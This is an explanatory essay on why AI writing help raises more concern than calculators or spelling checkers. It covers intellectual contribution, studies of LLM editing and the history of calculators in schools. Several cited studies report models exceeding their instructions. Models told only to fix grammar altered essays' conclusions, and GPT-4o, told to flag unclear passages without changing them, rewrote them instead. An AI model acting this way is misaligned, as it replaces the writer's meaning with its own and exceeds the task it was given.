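# Why AI help with writing raises stronger concerns than calculators or spelling checkers

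## What is being compared, and what is an intellectual contribution?

Generative AI is software that produces new text, pictures or other material in response to instructions. The kind that writes text is called a large language model (LLM), and the best-known product based on one is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Students soon began using it for essays, and schools and universities have argued ever since about how much of their writing students may leave to AI.

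People who think concern about AI writing help is excessive often compare AI to calculators and spelling checkers. In the 1970s some teachers feared that pocket calculators would leave children unable to do arithmetic, and spelling checkers raised a similar but smaller worry. Schools came to accept both, and these people expect them to accept AI too. Critics reply that they object to how much of the work AI can take over, not to saving effort in itself. A calculator or spelling checker takes over one small step, whereas an AI system can supply the question, the argument, the wording and the conclusion, so the person who hands in the work may have done little of the thinking.

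### "A calculator for words"

The best-known user of the comparison is Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. In January 2023, when schools were complaining about plagiarism, he said that people had adapted to calculators and changed what they tested in math class, according to Business Insider's *CEO of ChatGPT maker responds to schools' plagiarism concerns* (2023). That June, he used the phrase "sort of like a calculator for words" while speaking to students at Keio University in Tokyo, and said that take-home essays would probably never be the same and that teaching and evaluation would both have to change (The Japan Times, 2023). In Harvard Gazette's *Did student or ChatGPT write that paper?* (2024), he said the old reaction to calculators was overblown and rejected the idea that AI writing suits the sciences, where the findings matter most, but not the humanities, where the expression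 of ideas is central.

Altman's claim is mainly a prediction that schools will adapt to ChatGPT as they did to calculators. Schools panicked about calculators, then changed their lessons and tests, and mathematics survived. The prediction could come true even if ChatGPT were unlike a calculator in every other respect.

The programmer Simon Willison had used the same phrase in a narrower sense two months before the Keio talk. Willison (2023), in *Think of language models like ChatGPT as a "calculator for words"*, warned against using ChatGPT as a search engine because it invents facts. He advised people to paste in their own material and have the model summarise it, extract facts, make it punchier or suggest a title. On this reading, the user supplies the content and the machine manipulates it, much as a calculator manipulates numbers that someone types in. Altman's view at Harvard was broader,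 because he expected people to use the tool to "discover" ideas as well as to express them.

In *Two figures for generative AI*, the educational futurist Bryan Alexander gives perhaps the most sympathetic version of the calculator comparison. He points out that people seldom start with a sum ready to type in. They usually face story problems, which they have to translate into an operation before a calculator is any use, and then they have to do something with the answer. He thinks AI users are in the same position, because they must work out what to ask for and then pick, revise or redo what comes back. His comparison assumes that AI is as competent as a calculator, but he did not think the chatbots he was writing about were.

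The International Baccalaureate, an examining body, expects AI to become as everyday as spell checkers, translation software and calculators. The linguist Celeste Rodriguez Louro heard a speaker at a panel on education ask what the big deal was, since AI was "just a tool". Her article *Generative AI is not a 'calculator for words'* (2025) objects that comparing AI to a calculator makes it sound harmless and excuses its makers from scrutiny. In *The calculator analogy*, the philosopher Cristina Voinea and three co-authors, including Porsdam Mann, call the comparison a useful starting point but insufficient.

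### What each tool does when someone uses it

In Rodriguez Louro's example, a calculator given 888 ÷ 8 shows 111. It follows fixed rules, so the same keys give the same answer every time, but the user has to choose the calculation. In Voinea and colleagues' example of friends splitting a restaurant bill, the calculator adds and divides, but somebody at the table has to know which numbers to add and why division is the right operation.

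A basic spelling checker looks up each word in a stored list, marks the ones it cannot find and suggests near matches, which the writer can accept or ignore. It tends to miss real words used in the wrong place. Jisc, a British body that advises colleges and universities on technology, tested several tools for *From Typos to Tone* (2025) on a three-sentence paragraph with five planted errors. Microsoft Word, with no generative AI switched on, caught "differant" and "studie's" but missed "effected" for "affected", a wrong tense and a stray comma. It also could not rewrite a whole sentence.

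ChatGPT found all five errors and explained them. When the staff pasted in the paragraph with no instruction, it returned a reworded version. The test used only one paragraph and models that are now old, but the difference in the kind of help is plain enough. A language model estimates which fragment of text is likely to come next, picks one partly by chance, adds it and repeats, so two runs of the same request usually differ. Nothing in this procedure limits the model to one part of the job, so the same text box accepts a request to fix a comma or to write the essay.

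Product names are therefore a poor guide to what a student has done. A student who reports using only Grammarly may have corrected two commas or generated a thousand words. Grammarly began as a spelling and grammar checker, and many teachers still think of it that way. It now includes a chatbot that can edit a document or write new text, as Carleton College's *Grammarly Revisited* describes. *Grammarly Is a Cheating Machine* (2026), an article on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, lists writing whole papers, inserting citations and rewording passages that look machine-made among the things it can do. In the comments, a teacher reported that students will sincerely say a passage had its grammar fixed when it was rewritten.

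### Intellectual contribution

We learn little from the tool's name, so it helps to ask who made which choices in the work. A person's *intellectual contribution* to a piece of writing consists of the choices they made that give it its content: the question, ideas, evidence, reasoning, wording and final judgement. The *distribution* of intellectual contribution describes which of those choices the person made and which the tool made.

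Counting words does not capture a student's intellectual contribution. *NIRVANA* (2026), a dataset of students writing essays with ChatGPT, includes a measure of the proportion of words in the final essay that the student typed. A student who works out the ideas and structure, then has ChatGPT write the sentences and pastes them in, scores zero. *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (2026) surveys several richer descriptions, including one that sorts AI's part by the type of contribution, the amount, and who took the initiative. Initiative matters a good deal, because a student who asks AI to test a thesis she already holds is in a different position from one who asks what thesis to hold, even if their essays end up alike.

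Psychologists use the term *cognitive offloading* for handing a mental step to something outside one's head, such as a shopping list or a calculator. Offloading is fine in general, and whether it raises concern depends on which step is handed over. Voinea and colleagues suggest, as a possibility rather than a finding, that even a spelling checker may change habits over the years, because people who expect the software to catch their errors stop attending to spelling while they draft.

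### One history essay, four ways

Imagine four versions of one student's assigned 1,000-word essay on why Britain abolished its slave trade in 1807.

In version (a) the student reads, decides that mass petitioning did more than falling profits, writes the essay and runs a spelling checker, which catches "parliment". In (b) she writes the same essay, pastes it into an AI system and asks it to correct the grammar. In (c) she gives the AI the teacher's question before forming a view and asks for an outline. The AI returns a thesis about economic interests, four headings, events to mention under each and a line on how to conclude. She looks up the events and writes every sentence herself. In (d) she asks for the whole essay, then cuts a paragraph, corrects a date and changes phrases that do not sound like her.

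| Who chose the... | (a) Spelling checker | (b) AI grammar correction | (c) AI outline | (d) AI draft, student edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thesis | Student | Student | AI; student accepted it | AI; student accepted it |
| Evidence | Student | Student | Mostly AI; student looked it up | AI; student corrected a date |
| Order | Student | Student | AI | AI; student cut a paragraph |
| Wording | Student | Student, with AI changes | Student | AI, with student changes |
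| Conclusion | Student | Student, if the edits leave it alone | AI in outline, student in detail | AI; student accepted it |

Version (b) is less safe than it looks. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which three AI models revised 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT. Even when told to correct only grammar, the models often altered the writer's conclusion. One student had reasoned that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons", so perhaps America was not ready. After a grammar edit, the sentence read "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which is close to the reverse, and the "perhaps" was gone. The models also received an expert's comments on each essay, some of them about content, so they had more to work from than a request to fix grammar, but the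 paper reports that these comments reduced the drift in meaning.

A smaller comparison by August, Gray and colleagues (2026), *Does ChatGPT enhance equity for global health publications?*, is consistent with this. They gave eight paragraphs by Ugandan researchers to a professional copyeditor, the free version of Grammarly and a university-hosted GPT-4o. The GPT-4o tool made about ten times as many corrections as Grammarly and three times as many as the copyeditor. The team judged 51 of its 83 readability changes to be improvements. They had instructed it to flag unclear passages without changing them, but it flagged none, while the copyeditor flagged seven. A copyeditor who queries an unclear sentence lets the author decide what it means, whereas an AI that rewrites it without asking makes that decision itself. The paragraphs came from two papers, the model dates from 2024, and the request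 covered style as well as grammar, so the numbers will not transfer neatly to a student's essay. A student in version (b) who reads each change before accepting it keeps the essay her own, but if she just pastes back the result, she may be handing in a conclusion she never reached.

In version (c), the student wrote every word but came up with neither the thesis nor the order. *Project Rachel* (2025), a study of whether an AI can become a scholarly author, distinguishes AI-assisted writing, in which people use tools to refine their own ideas and prose, from AI-generated text, which a machine produces with minimal human involvement. Version (c) fits neither category. Much also depends on what the student did with the outline. If she had weighed the economic thesis against two others and kept it for reasons she could give, the judgement would be partly hers, but the table shows only that she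 accepted it.

For version (d), Abdulhai and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness, 55 of them with access to an AI model. About half of those 55 relied on it heavily. The share of essays that took no side was 68.9% higher among heavy users than among people who wrote without AI. The heavy users also found their essays less creative and much less in their own voice, though they were about as satisfied with them as the others were. Participants chose how much to use the model, so some of the gap may come from the kind of person who relies heavily on it. People who used it only for information or advice wrote essays much like those written without AI.

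### Learning, evidence and credit

Arguments about essays like these tend to run together three complaints that need separate answers.

One complaint is that the student learns less. A teacher sets the abolition essay so that the student will get better at weighing causes, and the essay is usually thrown away. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, commenting at Daily Nous, said he had no objection to forklifts on construction sites but did not think people should use them in the gym. The test of learning is *unaided performance*, meaning what a person can do after the tool is taken away. Here, the test is whether the student can argue about another historical cause next month with only a pen. Experiments can test this complaint by removing the tool and then examining people, but comparing essays written with and without AI does not show what the students learned.

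Another complaint is that the mark no longer shows what the student can do. Examiners call the knowledge or skill that a test is meant to measure its *construct*, and help undermines the test when it supplies the construct. Guidance from IB (2023) accepts spell checkers in most of its assessments because they do not mark the quality of language, but it bars software that improves the writing in language acquisition courses, where sentence structure earns marks. By that reasoning, versions (a) and (b) leave a history mark more or less intact, provided the grammar edit has not changed the argument, while (c) invalidates it even though the student writes all the prose. Besides making the mark unfair, this deprives the teacher of information. Menard argues in *Schools Should Judge AI by What Students Can Explain Without It* that the essay was meant to show where the student's reasoning held up,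 which a chatbot's essay cannot do. The relevant evidence here is about exam design and what markers can infer from a script.

The remaining complaint is about credit, meaning whether the person named on the work did it. Carleton College's *Plagiarism and Artificial Intelligence* offers students a rule of thumb: if a human being had done this work for you, would it still be okay? By that test, a friend may check the spelling but not write the essay. Many people would hesitate over a friend who supplied the thesis and the outline, and Carleton advises anyone who is unsure to avoid that use. Experiments on memory or test scores can't settle this question, because it depends on what authorship requires.

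The complaints don't always apply together. If the student in version (d) writes at the top that AI drafted the essay, the credit is honest, but she has practised no more than if she had hidden it, and the mark still tells her teacher little. If she is already an excellent historian, she may lose nothing by skipping the exercise, and the mark may be accurate by luck, but the credit is false. Outside school, where writing is not usually graded, often only the complaint about credit applies. Voinea and Porsdam Mann declare at the end of their article on the calculator comparison that they used AI, she for editing and preparing the abstract, he to edit and rephrase his arguments, and that all the authors take full responsibility for the content.

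## How does the argument go, and where do the tools differ?

The complaints about learning, evidence and credit all assume that it matters who made the choices in a piece of writing. The case against the calculator comparison starts from that assumption and adds some claims about the tools and the people who use them:

1. A piece of writing depends on many choices, from the question to the final judgement, and teachers, examiners and readers often have good reason to want the person named on it to have made the main ones.
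2. A calculator or spelling checker makes a narrow range of choices. The user has to make the rest, or there is nothing to hand in.
3. An LLM can make any of the choices, or all of them, in reply to a single request.
4. Many people who have such a tool will let it make choices that they should be making themselves.

The conclusion is that AI help with writing gives more reason for concern than calculators and spelling checkers do, and that the fact that schools adapted to those tools is weak evidence that they will adapt to AI as easily.

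Someone can accept this fairly modest conclusion and still think that most uses of AI are harmless, or that a ban would be foolish. The conclusion also doesn't apply where nobody cares who made the choices. If a landlord has ChatGPT write a notice about bin collection, the tenants only want to know which day to put the bins out.

The opening premise appeals even to people who are tired of asking whether a writer used AI. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *If It's Good Writing, So What if They Used AI?* (2026) summarises an essay by the writer Abi Awomosu, who thinks that question misses what matters. She cares whether the writer's own perspective and critical thinking shaped the core of the analysis. The premise about what people will do is a prediction that only evidence about real users can support. The comparison depends mostly on the remaining two premises, which are about the tools.

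### Framing, transformation and interpretation

Voinea and colleagues divide any task a student does with a tool into three stages. The student sets up the problem and gives the tool something to work on (framing), the tool works on it (transformation), and somebody decides what the result means and whether to believe it (interpretation). They argue that a calculator takes over only transformation, while an LLM can take over all three.

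Their example of splitting a restaurant bill shows how much a calculator leaves to its users. Suppose four friends owe £120, of which £40 went on wine, and one of them does not drink. They could pay £30 each, or they could share the wine among the three who drank it, so that one pays £20 and the others about £33. A calculator can work out either split, but the friends have to decide which is fair and work out what to type in. They also have to notice mistakes, such as when someone types an extra zero and the screen shows £300 each.

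Suppose one friend photographs the receipt and asks an AI system who owes what. The AI can choose the split, do the arithmetic and write a message to the group explaining why the result is fair. If the friend forwards the message without reading it closely, the friend has contributed little more than the photograph. If the friend instead tells the AI which split to use and checks the total, the AI does only what a calculator would do.

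A spelling checker fits the same scheme. The writer chooses the words before the checker compares them with its list, and then decides whether a flagged word such as "Wilberforce" is a mistake. But for the essay on the abolition of the slave trade, an LLM can propose the thesis, find reasons for it and write the paragraph that weighs them.

Handing work over to AI is hardest to see at the stage of interpretation, as in peer review, where scientists mostly judge what is good or bad in a paper. Abdulhai and colleagues compared 18,000 reviews from the 2026 round of ICLR, a large machine learning conference, choosing papers that had one review by a person and one that detection software classed as AI-generated. The AI reviews gave slightly higher scores (4.43 against 4.13 on average) and applied different standards. They were more than twice as likely to comment on whether others could reproduce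 the work, while human reviewers were 32% more likely to comment on its relevance. The comparison relied on the detector, which may have misclassified some reviews, and on another AI model to sort the comments into types. Still, a reviewer who signs an AI-generated review puts their name to a view of good research that isn't theirs or any other person's.

### Affordances

Voinea and colleagues explain why this matters using the idea of an *affordance*, a term the psychologist James Gibson introduced. A technology's affordances are the activities it makes possible or constrains in given circumstances. Voinea and colleagues stress that affordances also influence behaviour, because people are drawn towards whatever a tool makes easiest. So they are interested in what students tend to do with an LLM as well as what students could do with it if they were careful.

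They list three differences between the affordances of calculators and LLMs:

- **Polish.** A calculator shows a bare number, which nobody would mistake for a finished piece of work. An LLM returns fluent text that looks complete, so students are more likely to treat it as an answer than as something to start from.
- **Scope.** A student with a calculator can still get somebody else to set up the problem or judge the result, but the calculator will not do it. An LLM can do every stage, which makes it easier to hand over the whole chain of reasoning at once.
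- **Cost of checking.** If the user enters the right sum, a calculator gives the right result. An LLM can give a misleading answer to a perfectly good question, so the user has to check the answer as well as the question.

The broader scope of LLMs supports the premise about what they can do. Their polished output matters for the prediction about users, since people hand over more when the result looks ready to use. The effort of checking that output could make students either less or more involved. It may tempt them to skip the checking, but a student who knows that the AI makes mistakes has a reason to stay involved.

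Voinea and colleagues call their central claim conceptual, and the idea of an affordance alone cannot show how many students give in to the temptation. They think both tools can support or undermine learning, depending on whether the student keeps some responsibility for at least one stage. They describe two designs for the same essay assignment to show how much a teacher can influence this.

### Two students who save two hours

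Two students who save the same amount of time show why efficiency is not the point.

Tom and Leila both have to write the essay on abolition. Tom spells badly and would normally look up about sixty words in a dictionary, at two minutes each. A spelling checker saves him those two hours. Leila spells well, but she usually spends two hours going through her notes, deciding what she thinks and ordering her points. This time she asks an AI for an outline and writes from that.

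Tom and Leila saved the same amount of effort. Their teacher set the essay to make them weigh causes, which Tom did and Leila did not. If the concern were about saving effort, the teacher would have to be equally worried about both of them.

Even if Tom saved five hours with his spelling checker and Leila saved only twenty minutes with her outline, hers would still be the case to worry about.

Spelling checkers are not always harmless, though. If the assignment were a spelling test, Tom would be the one who had let a tool do the work that mattered. And Leila's teacher would have little to complain about if Leila spent the two hours testing the AI's thesis against her sources and rebuilding the argument.

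### Other reasons to worry about AI

Many objections to the calculator comparison have little to do with who did the thinking. Rodriguez Louro gives five reasons why it misleads people. Unlike calculators, chatbots can invent facts and try to persuade people. They raise deep ethical problems, because workers in Kenya sifted through traumatising material for a dollar or two an hour to help make ChatGPT, and AI data centres need new power plants and compete with people for water. They undermine autonomy by offering to make everyday decisions. They carry social and linguistic bias, handling mainstream English well but often rewording or erasing other varieties. Finally, one chatbot can do many unrelated tasks, such as editing a novel, writing code and offering a psychological profile of someone the user fancies.

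These are serious points, but they do not all support the same conclusion. It helps to ask whether each would trouble us as much if AI checked a student's commas as if it wrote her essay.

| Reason | Does it depend on how much of the thinking AI did? | Would more accurate models weaken it? |
|---|---|---|
| Errors and persuasion | Partly; a longer answer has more room for both | Yes for errors, not for persuasion |
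| Labour, energy and water | Hardly | No |
| Loss of autonomy | Yes | No |
| Bias against some kinds of English | Only partly; even a language edit can erase a dialect | Only if developers work on it |
| One system that does everything | Yes | No |

The Kenyan workers' complaint applies whether the student asked the chatbot to fix commas or to supply a thesis. Even if a company built a chatbot with well-paid staff and clean electricity, a student who got her whole argument from it would have contributed just as little. Rodriguez Louro's points about autonomy and the "everything machine" come closest to the argument about distribution, but they cover more than writing, including decisions about what to eat and when to kiss a date.

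### Why better models do not settle it

The most common objection to the comparison is that AI makes errors. In *The AI crisis for teaching*, the physicist Douglas Scott (2026) says he thinks AI is different from earlier changes such as the pocket calculator and the internet, partly because people can now ask a question and get a confident answer that is completely wrong.

One of Scott's own stories shows why this is a weak basis for the argument. In the early days of LLMs, he set his astrophysics students a homework calculation about gravitational lensing, the bending of light by matter. The well-known answer is one half. A student wrote on the course website that they kept getting two thirds and asked what they were doing wrong. Scott asked ChatGPT the same question, and it also gave two thirds, with a line-by-line calculation that had at least one algebra mistake. He concluded that the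 student had copied ChatGPT's answer and then put more effort into questioning the correct solution than into doing the work.

If ChatGPT had got the answer right, the student would have handed in one half with tidy working. The student would have contributed and learned no more than before, and Scott would have had no reason to suspect anything. Today's models are much better at mathematics, so this outcome is now the more likely one.

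Scott's wider complaint is about distribution. He writes that some of his colleagues talk of classes that score 98% on homework and then 37% on the final exam. These reports are anecdotal, but a mark of 98% means that nearly all the homework answers were correct.

*The Crutch or the Ceiling?* (2026), which compares essays that English learners wrote with different generations of LLMs, gives a similar warning. Advanced models improved vocabulary and reduced spelling errors, and stronger students used them for that sort of refinement. Among novices, better content and organisation went together with a higher percentage of AI-generated text. That pattern doesn't show how much the novices learned, but it gives no reason to expect a stronger model to leave more of the work to the student.

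The argument about errors still has some force, because models make mistakes and a history essay may have no agreed answer to check against. But that argument will weaken each year as models make fewer mistakes, whereas the argument about distribution would apply even to a model that made none. The argument about distribution might also get stronger, since people have less reason to stay involved when a tool is nearly always right.

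Developers could weaken the argument about distribution by designing products differently. Voinea and colleagues suggest study modes that give hints or ask questions instead of providing finished answers. These would help students who want to learn, but others could still get an essay from another product.

### Algebra software

The premise that older tools make only a narrow range of choices seems too simple for tools beyond the pocket calculator. Computer algebra systems work with symbols as well as numbers. They can integrate *x* cos *x* to get *x* sin *x* + cos *x* (plus a constant) without any arithmetic from the user, which students in a first calculus course spend weeks learning to do. Because a textbook exercise already frames the problem, the software can do practically all the remaining work.

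Long before ChatGPT, mathematicians were arguing about when students should let software solve problems for them. Bruno Buchberger proposed a rule in *Should Students Learn Integration Rules?* (1990). In each area of mathematics, students start with a "white box" phase, in which they study the theory and work through examples in full detail, and then move to a "black box" phase, in which they let the software solve the problems. The rule applies again at each level, so a student who has mastered integration can treat it as a black box while learning about differential equations.

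Doron Zeilberger explains the rule in *My Two Favorite Pedagogical Principles by Two of my Favorite Mathematicians* by contrasting it with the view of George Andrews and Dick Askey, two mathematicians who wanted even calculators out of the curriculum because they feared students would lose their feel for numbers. Buchberger thought they had a point, but that students should work out the details at some times and leave them to the machine at others.

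Algebra software therefore shows that the tools differ only in degree. Voinea and colleagues count symbolic algebra, calculus and simulation among the things calculators do, but argue that these all follow fixed rules and that someone still has to turn a real problem into mathematics and make sense of the result. This is a good reply for an engineer designing a bridge, but a weak one for a student working through a page of integrals, which are already in mathematical form.

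Defenders of AI could apply Buchberger's rule to writing, so that students would learn to build an argument themselves and then let AI do it. The rule would suit citations and reference lists well, because a student who can format one can format the next.

A thesis is different, because working out why Britain abolished the slave trade does not give a student a procedure for working out why the Roman Republic fell. It is therefore hard to say when the white box phase would end.

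### Friends, ghostwriters and briefing papers

Students have always been able to hand work to other people. A friend could suggest a thesis, a parent could rewrite a conclusion, and websites sold answers. Voinea and colleagues accept that a student with a calculator might rely on classmates to set up a problem or to judge whether an answer makes sense.

People in senior jobs openly rely on others to write for them. *Who's Doing Your Thinking (and Writing)?* (2026) recounts a university cabinet meeting where a vice president asked the provost, "Who's doing your thinking on this topic?", meaning only who wrote his briefing papers. The provost took offence and said that he was doing his own thinking. He may well have been right, since a person can question a paper that someone else drafted and reach his own decision. But the provost's job is to decide well, whereas a student's task is to get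 better at the work that the provost's staff did for him.

Students could already get a friend or a commercial service to write their essays, so AI did not create the problem of borrowed thinking. But this doesn't support comparing AI to a calculator, because schools never accepted essays written by a friend. AI makes the borrowing easier. A friend may be busy, refuse or ask awkward questions, and a commercial service costs money, whereas an LLM is available at any hour and will write the next essay too.

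Some of this borrowing replaces older kinds. Scott remarks that sites set up to help students cheat have essentially disappeared, which he counts among the good effects of AI. If their customers moved to chatbots, part of today's AI use is the same cheating done more cheaply. We can't tell from his remark how large that part is.

### Can people keep AI to light editing?

Light editing is the hardest case for the argument. If Leila writes her own essay and has an LLM correct the grammar, she seems to be using it like a spelling checker, and it should not matter that the same program could have written the essay. Even Scott thinks a "souped-up grammar checker" is surely fine, particularly for people writing in a second language, but then asks where to draw the line.

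The experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues, in which a grammar edit reversed a student's conclusion about self-driving cars, appears to answer this. The students had revised their own drafts after reading an expert's comments. The team gave the models the same drafts and comments and asked for five kinds of revision: general improvement, "minimal" edits, grammar only, finishing an incomplete essay, and expanding on its ideas. This let the team compare the models' revisions with the students' own.

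To measure changes in meaning, the researchers used software that gives each essay a position on a kind of map, where texts with similar content lie close together. The students' revisions moved their essays short distances in many directions. The models' general revisions moved essays further and mostly in the same direction, into an area where none of the human essays lay. The models also replaced much more of the vocabulary than the students did.

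These results are strong evidence about general revision but weaker evidence about light editing. The paper describes the minimal edits as making only necessary corrections, but the instruction in its appendix was to rewrite the essay at a similar word count, so extensive changes would be expected.

Requests for grammar alone changed the essays far less. Without the expert's comments, they moved the essays by 0.039 with one model and 0.051 with another, compared with 0.347 and 0.240 for the so-called minimal edits. These distances have no natural unit, but the minimal edits moved the essays about five to nine times as far. The comments reduced the drift when the models revised freely, but on a second version of the map, grammar edits with comments moved the essays about three times as far as grammar edits without them. The paper's main analysis included the comments, so this mixture of instructions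 probably led to the reversed conclusion.

That is partly reassuring for Leila, but an average can hide a few bad cases. Adding or removing a single "not" can also reverse an essay's conclusion while hardly moving the essay on the map.

Other work also suggests that what the writer asks for makes a great difference. In *MixDetect*, Bao, Ren and colleagues (2026) built software that estimates which words AI has changed and how heavily. They ran it on texts before and after applying nine of Grammarly's editing commands. "Fix any mistakes" changed the estimates only slightly, while commands to make a text more detailed or descriptive affected many more words. The software estimates changes to wording, so it cannot show whether a small change altered the argument.

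Asking AI to be careful is less effective than asking it to do less. In *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (2026) had three newer models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) revise 300 personal stories. All three made the stories more polished and less personal, with fewer contractions and fewer uses of "I". When asked to improve the story while preserving the author's voice, the models changed the style 32% less, but in the same direction. The content stayed close to the original by a measure like the map in the other study. None of the requests asked only for corrections, so these results apply to a student who asks AI to "improve" an essay. She will not get light editing just by also asking it to keep her voice.

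Then somebody has to check the changes, which is much easier when there are few of them. In *Same Change, Different Meaning*, Kaliutau (2026) planted one altered claim in each of 80 passages, for instance by changing "often" to "always", and asked four AI models whether the meaning had survived. In one version nothing else was different, and in another an AI had also reworded the sentences around the altered one. All four models did worse with the reworded passages. DeepSeek V4 Flash, for example, wrongly approved 12 of 73 passages when only the claim had changed and 60 of 77 when the surrounding sentences had changed too.

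A short checklist of things to look for, such as frequency and certainty, reduced DeepSeek's errors to 1 in 78. The judges were AI models, not students, and the rewording often changed other claims too, so some of the difference may have other causes. Still, a person could plausibly miss one changed word in a paragraph where every other sentence is new.

People do limit AI's role in their writing when they want to. In the experiment where 55 people could use an AI model while writing about money and happiness, 28 had it generate less than 40% of their text, and 12 had it generate none. The participants were paid volunteers with no grade at stake, so students facing a deadline may behave differently.

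The objection holds for the use it describes. If a student asks only for corrections and reads each one, the comparison with a spelling checker is roughly right. But she has to choose to ask only for corrections, whereas a basic spelling checker offers nothing else. A teacher who receives the essay also can't see what she asked for.

### The case for the comparison

Defenders of the comparison can grant most of this and still find the comparison useful. *AI Can Transform the Classroom Just Like the Calculator*, an opinion article in Scientific American, argues that technology, curriculum, teaching and assessment change together. It says calculators broadened mathematics education instead of ending it, and that teachers had to rethink what the subject was for. The article calls this a blueprint for AI. It recommends that teachers design assignments expecting students to use AI, and that they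 stop treating the college essay as the pinnacle of learning. It adds that AI could make reading and writing more accessible to students with learning disabilities.

Critics are right that the argument about distribution takes today's assignments for granted. If a task no longer needs a person to do it, a school can change the task. But they say little about what students would do in the new exercises while AI did its share. When calculators took over arithmetic, teachers could still examine how a student set up a problem and made sense of the answer. An LLM can also do both of those things, so it is less obvious what teachers could still examine while students are using one.

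Thomas Basbøll, who teaches university staff about writing instruction, offers a better defence because he accepts the comparison and draws a stricter lesson from it. In *Calculators, Screwdrivers, and Other Tools*, he says we can decide what a mathematics student should be able to do without a calculator, or a history student without the internet. AI "generalizes this problem", so each field now has to decide what its students should be able to do on their own.

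A participant in one of Basbøll's courses objected that this was like asking what a carpenter should be able to do without a screwdriver, since learning the craft means learning the tools. Basbøll replied that an apprentice should be able to explain how to go about a job with empty hands, choose suitable boards from the woodshed and judge rough dimensions by eye. He adds that teachers of quantitative methods tell him about students who don't notice when a spreadsheet result is a thousand times too large or has the wrong sign. Estimating without a calculator would give them a sense of what they were calculating.

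He wants students to take separate examinations with and without their tools, and he thinks writing teachers must accept AI much as mathematics teachers accepted calculators. He argues that because AI can now produce passable work in almost any academic subject, universities have to find what students can do by themselves after three to five years of study and test them on it.

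## What happened with calculators and spelling checkers?

People who compare AI to calculators are claiming that schools feared calculators, tried them and found little to fear. The historical record mostly supports this, but the dispute lasted about twenty-five years, researchers found exceptions among younger and weaker pupils, and students still have to do part of many mathematics exams without a calculator.

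### The dispute from 1975 to 2000

Pocket calculators became cheap in 1974 and 1975. Voinea and colleagues quote a 1975 news report in which some teachers feared that calculators would "make pencil-and-paper math obsolete" and that children would be unable to count when the batteries ran out. Reformers hoped that children who spent less time on long sums would have more time to solve problems. Slide rules and logarithm tables had prompted similar worries, but Voinea and colleagues describe the calculator as the first such case that researchers studied systematically.

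Children had calculators well before schools used them regularly. *Using Calculators in Pre College Education* (1981) cites a national assessment in which 75% of American 9-year-olds and 85% of 17-year-olds owned a calculator or could use one outside class. Yet few mathematics teachers in Kansas were using them regularly in 1986, and none in Lawrence, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *25 years ago* (2011). In 1987 the education professor Marilyn Suydam estimated that between 20% and 50% of American elementary classes used them to some extent. She told the Los Angeles Times, in *Educators Adding Up Benefits of Calculators*, that parents who insisted on computers for their schools often opposed calculators because they feared their children would never be able to do without them.

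Rothman (1986), in *Math*, describes a small protest by teachers outside the annual conference of the National Council of Teachers of Mathematics (NCTM), an American association that had just recommended calculators at every level of school. One placard read "The Button's Nothin' Till the Brain's Trained". The protest's leader, John Saxon, had a commercial stake because he published back-to-basics textbooks. He accepted calculators in high school and perhaps junior high, but thought younger children needed years of tedious practice to get the feel for numbers that using a calculator well requires. Buchberger later proposed a similar rule for algebra software, that students should work through the details themselves before using the software to do them.

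Parents in Lawrence had the simpler objection that children could "cheat". Teachers there replied that calculators were for problems in which "long computation is not the end result". So children could use one when the exercise wasn't about calculating. Exam boards later based their rules on much the same idea.

A lesson that the Los Angeles Times reporter watched shows what the reformers wanted. Fourth-graders in Santa Ana, California, pretended to have $25 to spend at a restaurant. In groups of four, they chose dishes from a menu and used calculators to add up the bill, with tax and tip. They added a soda if they had money left, or gave up a chocolate sundae if they were short. One group spent $24.78. When a visiting teacher asked how much change they would get, the group looked blank until one child suggested two dimes. The children used calculators only for the adding and did the rest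 themselves. The school also held a weekly speed test in basic arithmetic.

Officials were slower to accept calculators. In 1988 the NCTM asked the heads of the state education departments to endorse calculators for all students, in classes and on the related exams. Several of them had deep reservations, and the request led to the longest debate of their annual meeting (Mathis, 1988, *Using Calculators in Math Courses Doesn't Add Up, Some Chiefs Say*).

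The NCTM pressed on, and in 1989 it published national standards that gave less weight to calculation on paper. *Computation Skills, Calculators, and Achievement Gaps* (Loveless, 2004) reports that all but two states had modelled their own standards on them by 2000. Mathematicians and parents objected that pupils learn the structure of mathematics by mastering skills like long division. In its revised standards of 2000, the NCTM softened its language and called for children to compute fluently with whole numbers by the end of fifth grade, but it still held that schools should emphasise calculation less.

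The dispute therefore ended in a compromise, about 25 years after calculators became cheap. If schools take as long to adapt to AI, today's pupils will be well into their working lives before the dispute ends.

### What the experiments found

Researchers ran experiments throughout the dispute. In a typical one, some classes used calculators in mathematics lessons while others covered the same material without them, then both groups took a test. To combine results from many experiments, researchers convert each result into an effect size, which is the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. If the standard deviation is 10 marks, an effect size of +0.2 means the calculator group scored two marks higher on average.

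Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart published the best-known combined analysis, or meta-analysis, in 1986. They used 79 research reports, which Hembree had collected for his doctoral thesis. Ellington followed in 2003 with 54 studies, most of them later, and 22 of them concerned graphing calculators. Hodgen, Foster and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Mathematics in Key Stages Two and Three*, set the two side by side in a review for the Education Endowment Foundation, an English charity that funds research on teaching. These are the average effect sizes:

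| What the researchers measured | Hembree and Dessart (1986) | Ellington (2003) |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation, in tests without calculators | +0.14 | −0.02 |
| Calculation, in tests with calculators | +0.64 | +0.41 |
| Problem solving | +0.20 | +0.22 |
| Attitude to mathematics | +0.19 | +0.20 |

The top row is the most relevant to the fear about flat batteries because it shows how pupils perform without a calculator. Hembree (1984), in *Model for meta-analysis of research in education*, concluded that using calculators alongside traditional teaching would improve the average pupil's paper-and-pencil skills in every grade but one. Ellington's figure is almost zero, which supports the more cautious conclusion that calculators do not harm those skills. Hodgen and colleagues give her study more weight because calculators and pupils' familiarity with them had changed a lot by the time of her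 study. They conclude that calculators do not generally hinder arithmetic and rate the evidence as strong.

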